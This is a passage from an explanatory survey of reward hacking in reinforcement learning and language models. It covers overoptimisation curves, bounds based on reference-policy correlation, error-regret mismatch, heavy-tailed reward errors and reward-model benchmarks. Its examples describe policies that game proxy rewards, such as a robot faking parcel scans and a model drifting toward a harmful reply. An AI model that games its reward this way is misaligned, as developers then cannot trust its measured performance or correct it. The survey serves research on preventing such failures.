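Weak correlation between proxy and true reward doesn't explain most of these failures. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs, once for a policy less than 1 percent of the way through training and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policy but usually still high, and it was negative only when average speed was the proxy for commute time. Even if the two rewards are highly correlated across the runs of one policy, true reward can fall when training replaces that policy with another.

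### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

Language models need a different measure of optimisation, because nobody can list the occupancies of all possible replies. Researchers usually measure how far the new policy has moved from the initial one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

Here π₀ is the initial policy, and for a language model we average the sum over requests. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the delivery robot, the policy that always delivers carefully is log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats from P0. A policy that ever scans falsely is infinitely far from P0, because P0 gives false scans a probability of zero.

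Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise a language model against a reward model. It draws n replies from the initial policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It requires no training of the policy, and for any given n it is a fixed policy. Gao and colleagues use the standard formula for its KL divergence from the initial policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives only 5.9 nats even when n is 1,000.

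The researchers wanted to measure how true quality changes as n grows or as reinforcement learning continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared pairs of replies, and its choices were used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policies and reward models were all from the GPT-3 family. The researchers could then check the gold score of a policy at any point as it was optimised against a proxy.

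The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the initial policy's gold score set to 0, two curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In both curves, α sets the early gain and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement learning curve holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

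Taking α = 1 and β = 0.1 as round numbers for best-of-n gives:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| about 2 × 10¹¹ | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 5, with a gold score of 2.5, and returns to zero at d = α/β = 10. Beyond that, the optimised policy is worse than the one it started from. With these coefficients, nobody would see the peak in practice, because reaching it takes about 200 billion replies to each request. Doubling β to 0.2 reduces that number to about 1,400 and halves the gold score at the peak. A modest change in the quality of the reward model can therefore determine whether the fall is only a theoretical possibility or happens quickly in practice.

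Larger reward models had smaller values of β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. This is compatible with the results on larger networks in traffic and COVID control, where size affected which strategies a policy could learn at all.

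Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so an evaluator can't use KL to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike. Penalising KL divergence in the reward had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings, and it doesn't show what staying near a reference policy can guarantee.

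Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart. But normal noise cannot make the gold score fall, so they think β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any in those comparisons. They didn't expect adversarial Goodhart from models this weak, and they caution that the curves may no longer hold once models are capable of it.

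Retraining the reward model during optimisation should help. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with fresh comparisons at each stage, the reinforcement learning curve rises by β · d · log k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up. Retraining does not reduce the part of the error that α reflects.

The gold model limits all these results because the curves leave out any gap between its scores and what people actually want.

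### Later models

These experiments are four years old, and their models are small and weak by current standards. A 2024 study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extended the work to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning in the earlier experiments also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones, so GPT-4 took the place of the gold model.

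In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to the original setup with newer models to study how much the amount of preference data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, sampled up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 test requests, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

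Their theory treats optimisation as the selection problem from the start of this section. Suppose the true rewards of the possible replies are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of σ. The best of n replies is then about σ√(2 log n) above average, and choosing it costs about log n nats. A policy with a KL divergence of K therefore can't gain more than σ√(2K), which explains why the early gains rise with the square root of KL. The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and carry no information about any others, so the gain can't exceed roughly what the best of those 2M would give. Together:

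gain ≤ σ√( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2M) } )

This estimate leaves out a factor for comparisons that are irrelevant to the request at hand. Using 500 times as much data, 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, raises the limit set by the data by 37 percent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The limit also suggests how hard to optimise, because raising the KL divergence much above log M brings no further gain and may do harm.

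The measured peaks did grow this slowly. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, against 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. A line in log M explained 99.0 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the preference labels had no noise, √(log M) did fit the two larger proxies significantly better. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

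The difference hardly matters to a developer, because under either formula each further gain needs many times more data. A more serious limitation is that the search stopped at 8,192 replies, or about 8 nats. For the largest dataset, log M is 12.6, so the highest score found there may not be the real peak.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights replies the initial policy has already produced. Neither method can return a reply from outside that sample. A policy that changes through training can produce replies that were extremely rare before, and the reward model is least likely to have data on those replies. Aouad and colleagues leave training actual policies, and using human preferences in place of the gold model, to future work.

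## How far does evidence from one policy carry over to another?

A company can check a proxy against real outcomes only by observing how some policy behaves. It then uses the proxy to train a new policy, which may behave differently. Laidlaw and colleagues (ICLR 2025) define reward hacking relative to the policy that supplied the evidence, and give a theorem about how much that evidence guarantees for a new policy.

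### Correlation under a reference policy

In this definition, a reward function is a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, weighted by that policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. A proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it has a lower true value than the reference policy.

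This definition is much less strict than unhackability, which a single misordered pair of policies rules out. The robot's corrected proxy, which gives −0.9 for a false scan instead of −1, misorders some pairs of policies. It isn't hackable under the new definition, though, because its optimal policy, always delivering carefully, is also optimal under the true reward. The original scanner proxy is still hackable, whether the reference policy is P0 or P1. The correlation requirement also excludes rewards that nobody would mistake for the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

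Laidlaw and colleagues argue that learned reward models usually qualify as proxies. They prove that, under the reference policy, if a model's average squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

The definition leaves out some failures. A policy can exploit the proxy's errors without counting as reward hacking if it makes up enough of the damage elsewhere to still do better than the reference policy, which is easy when the reference policy is poor.

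A test based on correlation with the true reward also excludes some good rewards, because potential-based shaping can change the correlation. In the version of the robot problem with a charging dock, the policy earned 1.9 for a delivery and 0 for charging. Potentials of 20 at the depot and 18 at the dock change these rewards to −1.9 and 0. The correlation with the true reward is then −1, even though the shaped reward ranks every policy correctly.

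### A lower bound on the true value

Write J for a policy's normalised value under the true reward, which for the robot is its average reward per step, and J̃ for the same quantity under the proxy. The reference policy is π₀, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every policy π that does nothing the reference policy never does:

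(J(π) − J(π₀)) / σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (J̃(π) − J̃(π₀)) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

The left side is the change in true value, in standard deviations. On the right, the company can measure the change in proxy value, and the square root is a penalty that grows as the correlation weakens or as the new policy moves away from the reference policy. The distance χ² is the chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures:

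χ² = Σₛ,ₐ dπ(s,a)² / dπ₀(s,a) − 1

The χ² divergence is zero when the two policies have the same occupancies, and large when the new policy often does something the reference policy rarely does. If the reference policy takes an action 1 percent of the time and the new policy always takes it, χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99.

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Applying this to the difference and rearranging gives the bound.

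The right side is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, because the rescaled proxy gain can't exceed √χ² either. A weaker correlation lowers this maximum despite the factor 1/r: the multiplier of √χ² is 0.63 when r is 0.9 and 0.24 when r is 0.46.

Suppose P1 is the reference policy and the robot switches to always scanning falsely. Under P1, the correlation is 0.46, and the standard deviations are 0.30 for the true reward and 0.27 for the proxy. The average proxy reward rises from 0.815 to 2, or by 4.38 standard deviations, and the penalty is √(0.787 × 99) = 8.83. The right side of the inequality is then about −9.65. Multiplying this by the true reward's standard deviation shows that the average true reward can fall by at most 2.91. It actually falls by 1.785, from 0.785 to −1.

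The correlation by itself would be a poor guide. Suppose the reference policy made fewer false scans than P1 and delivered hastily instead:

| False scans under the reference policy | Correlation | χ² | Largest fall the theorem allows | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (P1) | 0.46 | 99 | 2.91 | 1.785 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.93 | 999 | 1.88 | 1.80 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 999,999 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
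| Never (P0) | 1 | Infinite | No limit | 1.80 |

As false scans become rarer, the proxy looks better, but a robot that switches to making them does as much damage as before. The theorem accounts for this because χ² grows about as fast as 1 − r² shrinks. P0 never scans falsely, so its correlation is perfect and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Training on the bound

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective by dropping everything that doesn't depend on the new policy:

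maximise J̃(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

With P1 as the reference policy, λ is 0.24. Here is how four of the robot's policies score:

| Policy | Careful | Hasty | False scan | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Always careful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Always scan falsely | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.39 |
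| Highest objective | 0.948 | 0 | 0.052 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The penalty achieves its main purpose of ranking the policy that always scans falsely last. The policy with the highest objective is also truly better than P1, by 0.11, when the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.06. But this policy scans falsely five times as often as P1, and it still isn't reward hacking under the definition. Always delivering carefully is the best policy of all, yet it scores below P1 because it loses the high proxy reward for false scans and is penalized for moving away from P1, as it would be for any other change.

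The objective also cannot guarantee an improvement in general. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero. Optimising the bound then means keeping the reference policy. This is safe, and little is lost if that policy was already close to the best achievable.

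### Why limit occupancies rather than action probabilities?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises the KL divergence between the new and the initial policy's action probabilities, averaged over the states the new policy visits. Small changes in those probabilities can add up over many steps. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, Laidlaw and colleagues compare two policies with similar action probabilities. One tends to give slightly less insulin, and the patient's glucose levels under it end up far outside the healthy range.

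They also prove that this can defeat nearly any penalty on action probabilities, however heavily the designer weights it. Their counterexample has four states, two of which are there only to give the proxy the required correlation. The other two are a good state, where the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is −1, and a bad state, where the true reward is −1 and the proxy reward is 1. At each step in the good state, the agent either stays or moves to the bad state, which it can't leave.

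Suppose the correlation is 0.5, γ is 0.99, and the reference policy moves with 1 percent probability per step. The reference policy then has equal occupancy in the good and bad states. Raising this probability to 2 percent gives the bad state about twice the occupancy of the good one. The proxy value rises by 0.083 and the true value falls by the same amount, while the average KL divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.0003 nats. A KL penalty would need a weight of about 250 to cancel the proxy's gain, and the necessary weight grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

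The occupancies show the change much more clearly. Their chi-squared divergence is 0.028, so the penalty in the bound is √(0.75 × 0.028), or about 0.14, which is more than the gain of 0.083. (Comparing states alone is enough here because neither reward depends on the action.)

For a chatbot that gives one reply to one request, limiting action probabilities is equivalent to limiting occupancies, because the reply leads to no later states. The two KL penalties are also equal when each word fragment counts as an action, since only one sequence of fragments leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between the two to matter for language models trained over long conversations or with tools.

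The choice of divergence also matters. A policy that always scans falsely has a KL divergence from P1 of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and a χ² divergence of 99. If the reference policy made only one false scan in a million steps, the KL divergence would rise to only 13.8 nats, but the χ² divergence would rise to 999,999.

### Results in five environments

In large problems, Laidlaw and colleagues use a second neural network, called a discriminator, to compare occupancies. It is trained to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's, and its output estimates how much more often the new policy visits each pair. Training the new policy subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward wherever that ratio is high.

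They tested this on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, a version of the tomato grid, and a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The entries are true rewards, so higher is better:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Best penalty on action probabilities | Best penalty on occupancies | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
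| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as for actions | Not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but unpenalised training produced a policy with lower true reward than the reference. With the best penalty, the trained policy exceeded the reference in every environment. In the glucose and pandemic environments, penalising action probabilities gave almost no improvement or none, as expected from the counterexample.

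A developer could not count on results this good, because each figure is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and choosing that strength requires the true reward. The kind of occupancy penalty also mattered. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty based only on states reached −2.18, worse than either penalty on action probabilities. For the language model, chi-squared scored only slightly higher than KL, 16.94 against 16.81, and the "true" reward was itself a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

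### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

The bound for always scanning falsely was looser than necessary, at 2.91 against an actual fall of 1.785. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case. Among all reward functions that have a given mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, they find the one that is worst for the new policy and train the policy to do as well as possible against it.

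After rescaling, any such reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy's part is known. The remainder could be anything with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the worst case assumes that the new policy moves towards exactly the actions where it is lowest. With a for the rescaled proxy gain, the change in true value, again in standard deviations, is at least:

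r·a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²)

We subtract a² because the part of the policy change that lies along the proxy can't also lie along the remainder. For the switch from P1 to always scanning falsely, the largest possible fall is now 1.785, which equals the actual fall.

The match is exact because the robot has only three actions. Fixing the mean, standard deviation and correlation leaves two possible reward functions. One is the true reward, and the other gives about 0.76 for a careful delivery, 0.75 for a hasty one and 3.79 for a false scan.

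The policy with the best worst case delivers carefully 95.2 percent of the time and scans falsely 4.8 percent of the time. It earns 0.905 per step under either reward function, a guaranteed gain of 0.12 over P1. It makes most of its false scans in case they turn out to be very valuable, a possibility that could be ruled out by checking what happened to one falsely scanned parcel. Worst-case training makes good use of the evidence from P1, but it doesn't replace that check.

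Larger problems leave infinitely many candidate rewards, many of them absurd. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time, with no negative weights. This version had the best worst-case result when the list of features was right. It did less well when they judged policies on features missing during training, such as the political cost of restrictions in the pandemic simulation.

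The worst-case reward has no lower limit for actions the reference policy never takes, so avoiding them is essential. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still took some of these actions, because the discriminator had too little training to detect them. Training it longer reduced the problem.

Liu and colleagues' own policies had the best worst-case results overall and did about as well as the others on the true reward. But those scores exclude runs that contained actions unseen under the reference policy, where the evidence is weakest. The researchers report those runs separately. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator found no unseen actions, but Liu and colleagues say it may have missed them.

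They also criticise the earlier experiments for using the true reward to choose the assumed correlation. They chose it by worst-case return instead, which gave values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This avoids using the true reward, but a policy's guarantee still depends on whether the assumed correlation is right.

### Low average error, maximum regret

Developers more often judge a reward model by its average error on test data. Under P1, the scanner proxy has an average error of only 0.03 per step, but the policy that maximizes it always scans falsely and has the maximum regret of 2 per step.

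Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They prove the reassuring result that, for a fixed data distribution, a small enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. They also prove a discouraging one: for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions still allow high regret.

If every state-action pair has some chance of appearing in the data, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. If the average error is ε and the rarest pair has probability p, the error on any pair is at most ε/p. The proxy can therefore overstate the value of its own optimal policy by at most ε/p per step, and understate the value of the truly best policy by at most the same amount, so the regret per step is at most 2ε/p.

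For the scanner proxy under P1, this limit is 6, which is uninformative because the regret can't exceed 2. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be 0.0005 or less. For a language model with 10⁴⁷ possible replies, some reply has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷, so the same guarantee would require an average error too small for any test set to establish.

The discouraging result is that for any error, however small, some realistic data distribution allows a reward model to have that error and still produce a policy with high regret. One such model gives the highest possible reward to the actions of a bad policy, which are rare in the data, and matches the true reward everywhere else. The bad policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can beat it. The average error is at most the probability of those actions times the range of the rewards.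 The scanner proxy is nearly the same but goes further, giving a false scan a reward of 2 instead of 1.

Collecting different data may only change which bad policies the data covers poorly. If 1,000 bad policies have no actions in common, the actions of at least one of them make up no more than a thousandth of the data, whatever the developer collects.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises distance from a reference policy. Suppose a language model gives one harmful reply once in a million times, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The true reward is −1 for the harmful reply and between 0 and 1 for all others. A reward model assigns the harmful reply a reward of 20 and is otherwise perfect, so its average error over the language model's replies is about 0.00002. To get the optimal policy, we multiply each reply's initial probability by e raised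 to its modelled reward, then rescale. Before rescaling, the harmful reply has a value of about 485 and all the others together have at most 2.7, so the trained model gives the harmful reply more than 99 percent of the time.

A chi-squared penalty of the same weight would make this harder. For a reply with probability p, √χ² is about 1/√p, so the reward model would have to overrate the harmful reply by about 1,000 before always giving it became worthwhile. The average absolute error would still be only 0.001, but the average squared error would be about 1, however rare the reply was. Correlation depends on squared errors, which is why it suits chi-squared divergence.

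### Heavy-tailed errors

That example depended on one badly overrated reply in just the right place. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that a KL penalty can fail without that arrangement if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Take all replies with a proxy reward above some threshold t, and raise their total probability to 10/t. Each of them earns more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, wherever the threshold is. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such replies were to begin with. The table compares a heavy tail, where the initial probability of exceeding t is t⁻³, with an exponential tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ:

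| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 10⁸ |

The same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats with the exponential tail, but the required divergence becomes almost zero with the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy value and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

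If the true reward has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence from the initial policy can change the true value only slightly. The new policy therefore has an enormously higher proxy value than the initial one but about the same true value, a result that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Under the definition based on a reference policy, this isn't necessarily reward hacking, because the true value doesn't have to fall.

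In the same example, the χ² divergence grows from 10⁵ to 10⁸ as the KL divergence shrinks, so a cap on χ² divergence would rule these policies out. This works whenever the proxy reward has finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack. Capping the reward also works, but it can introduce other errors. For example, an agent that trades shares for a capped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

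The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed weight on the KL penalty, the KL divergence and the proxy reward would both keep growing. They expect more trouble when developers instead adjust the weight to hold the KL divergence at a target, because it is then easier to gain reward by making a few extreme replies more extreme than by improving all the others.

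The outlook is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward also has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This result can fail without independence. Suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its errors have light tails. But a very high score almost always comes from a mediocre reply with a large error, so the expected true reward of the highest-scoring replies tends to 0, the overall average.

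To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards that two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, but the evidence was ambiguous for the larger model on random text. They also searched for texts that the larger model would give extremely high rewards. A policy that returned the best text they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so that text doesn't offer a way to get a high average reward with little divergence.

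Their search covered only a small part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, optimisation shouldn't lower the gold score, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall when they optimised against reward models of this general kind. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent, and that whatever earns a reply an undeserved score also tends to make it worse.

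## Do tests of a reward model on fixed responses predict the results of training on it?

Training a language model on a reward model takes a lot of computing, so developers usually test the reward model first on responses that already exist. A typical benchmark has two stored responses to each prompt, one of which people or a stronger model judged to be better. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score, and guessing would give 50 percent. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), most benchmarks use accuracy, but researchers still don't understand well how accuracy relates to the performance of the trained policy.

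Accuracy avoids one of the problems with values because it depends only on the order of the responses to a prompt, so adding 50 to every score doesn't change it. But it does depend on which responses are in the test. Suppose we treat the delivery robot's actions as responses and draw pairs of different actions from P0. The scanner proxy then has an accuracy of 100 percent, because it only has to rank careful delivery above hasty delivery. Its accuracy is 96 percent with pairs drawn from P1, and 33 percent if all three possible pairs count equally.

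The stored responses in a benchmark usually come from a mixture of models other than the policy the developer wants to train, so accuracy measures how well the proxy judges those other models' output. Training will also change the policy's own output.

### Similar accuracy, different results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, swapping the labels on a different share of the training pairs for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each proxy, they measured how much optimising against it raised the gold score, as a share of the rise from optimising against the gold model directly. They used best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimisation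 (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh for correlations of this size. More worryingly, they found that reward models with nearly the same accuracy could lead to quite different results. The reward models in the study differed only in the noise in their labels, so accuracy may have predicted results better here than it would among reward models from different developers.

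If the proxy's errors were independent normal noise, accuracy would tell us all we need to know. Let d be the share of a high proxy score that we can expect to be real, which is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. Then:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

For the company that chose among suppliers' policies, d was one half, which corresponds to an accuracy of 75 percent. Wen and colleagues computed this curve numerically and found reward models that were far from it. As n grew, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but fell clearly for nearly every proxy with another, although the accuracies were similar. They suspect that forms of Goodhart's law other than selection on noise also contributed.

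Testing the reward model on responses from the policy it will train did not consistently improve the predictions. The correlation with training results rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the responses mattered more than which policy they came from. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a very good response with a middling one, and for best-of-n, a middling response with a poor one. PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to correctly judge better responses than the initial policy usually gives.

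### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy ignores how far apart a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this distance matters for policy gradient methods such as PPO. These methods change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

In the simplest case, each action has one parameter, called a logit, and the action's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. Each logit then changes at the rate

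π(a) · (r(a) − average reward under π)

When all the likely actions earn almost the same reward, the bracket is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes. Reward variance, the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean under the current policy, measures how well the reward model separates the likely actions.

Suppose the robot starts from P0 and training has to raise the share of careful deliveries from 60 to 90 percent. Here are three possible reward functions:

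| Reward function | Careful | Hasty | False scan | Pairs in the right order | Variance under P0 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Compressed | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000024 | 50 |
| Stretched | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The compressed reward ranks everything correctly, but training on it takes 50 times as long as training on the true reward. The stretched reward wrongly prefers a false scan to a hasty delivery, yet training on it is the fastest. Its mistake does no harm here because P0 never scans falsely. All three rewards already run from −1 to 1, so putting them on a common scale wouldn't help. The compressed reward uses nearly all of that range on an action that the policy doesn't take.

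Razin and colleagues prove a limit for language models that generate text one token at a time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold, if nothing else changes. For the robot, the variance differs by a factor of 2,500, which raises the minimum about 14-fold, and the actual slowdown is greater.

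Two further theorems assume that every response has its own parameter and that training follows the exact gradient. For any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while some reward model that gets almost every pair wrong raises it quickly. Which of two reward models works better for training can also depend on the initial policy. These theorems show only that such cases exist, and Razin and colleagues stress that they don't imply accurate reward models are bad for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well for training and others work badly.

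Their main experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and a published reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and stored responses from a public dataset. They also built a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. Three of the proxies, the compressed model and the gold model compare as follows:

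| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on stored responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored responses. Combining variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence about reward models in general, as Razin and colleagues also point out.

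For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself. Over longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner with the proxies and could fall. Proxies that were accurate on stored responses but much less accurate on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking. So variance helps predict how quickly a policy improves, but a proxy with high variance and low accuracy can quickly train it toward the wrong responses.

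None of this affects best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. For that method, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### RewardBench 2

The same difference between best-of-n and training appears in a larger set of tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score the one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. The prompts cover six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", which are questions with several equally good answers. About 70 percent of the prompts are unpublished ones from real users. The responses come from 20 language models, except for a few written by people.

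Malik and colleagues tested how well the scores predict best-of-n results. They used one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and similar skills. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

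That is a strong result, but best-of-16 is a mild form of optimisation, with a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the initial policy. It also closely resembles the benchmark, since in both cases the reward model selects from a fixed list of responses generated without its influence.

The benchmark predicted much less about the results of PPO, where the reward model affects which responses the policy produces next. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. The reward models that scored worst on the benchmark gave poorer results, but across scores from 49.8 to 68.5, the trained models performed about equally well, as long as the reward model suited the policy. Because they reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, a policy that improved and then got worse would still look good.

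Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy. Several of the top scorers were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its base model with Tulu 3 8B SFT but was fine-tuned differently. Even this mismatch was enough that they often improved the policy little or not at all. Reward models trained on a different kind of prompt from those used in PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model rather than download the reward model itself.

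### Which errors do harm?

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how each kind of mistake affects policy gradient training. In one of their examples, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1. The initial policy gives the best response a probability of 0.05, the mediocre one 0.5 and each bad one 0.15.

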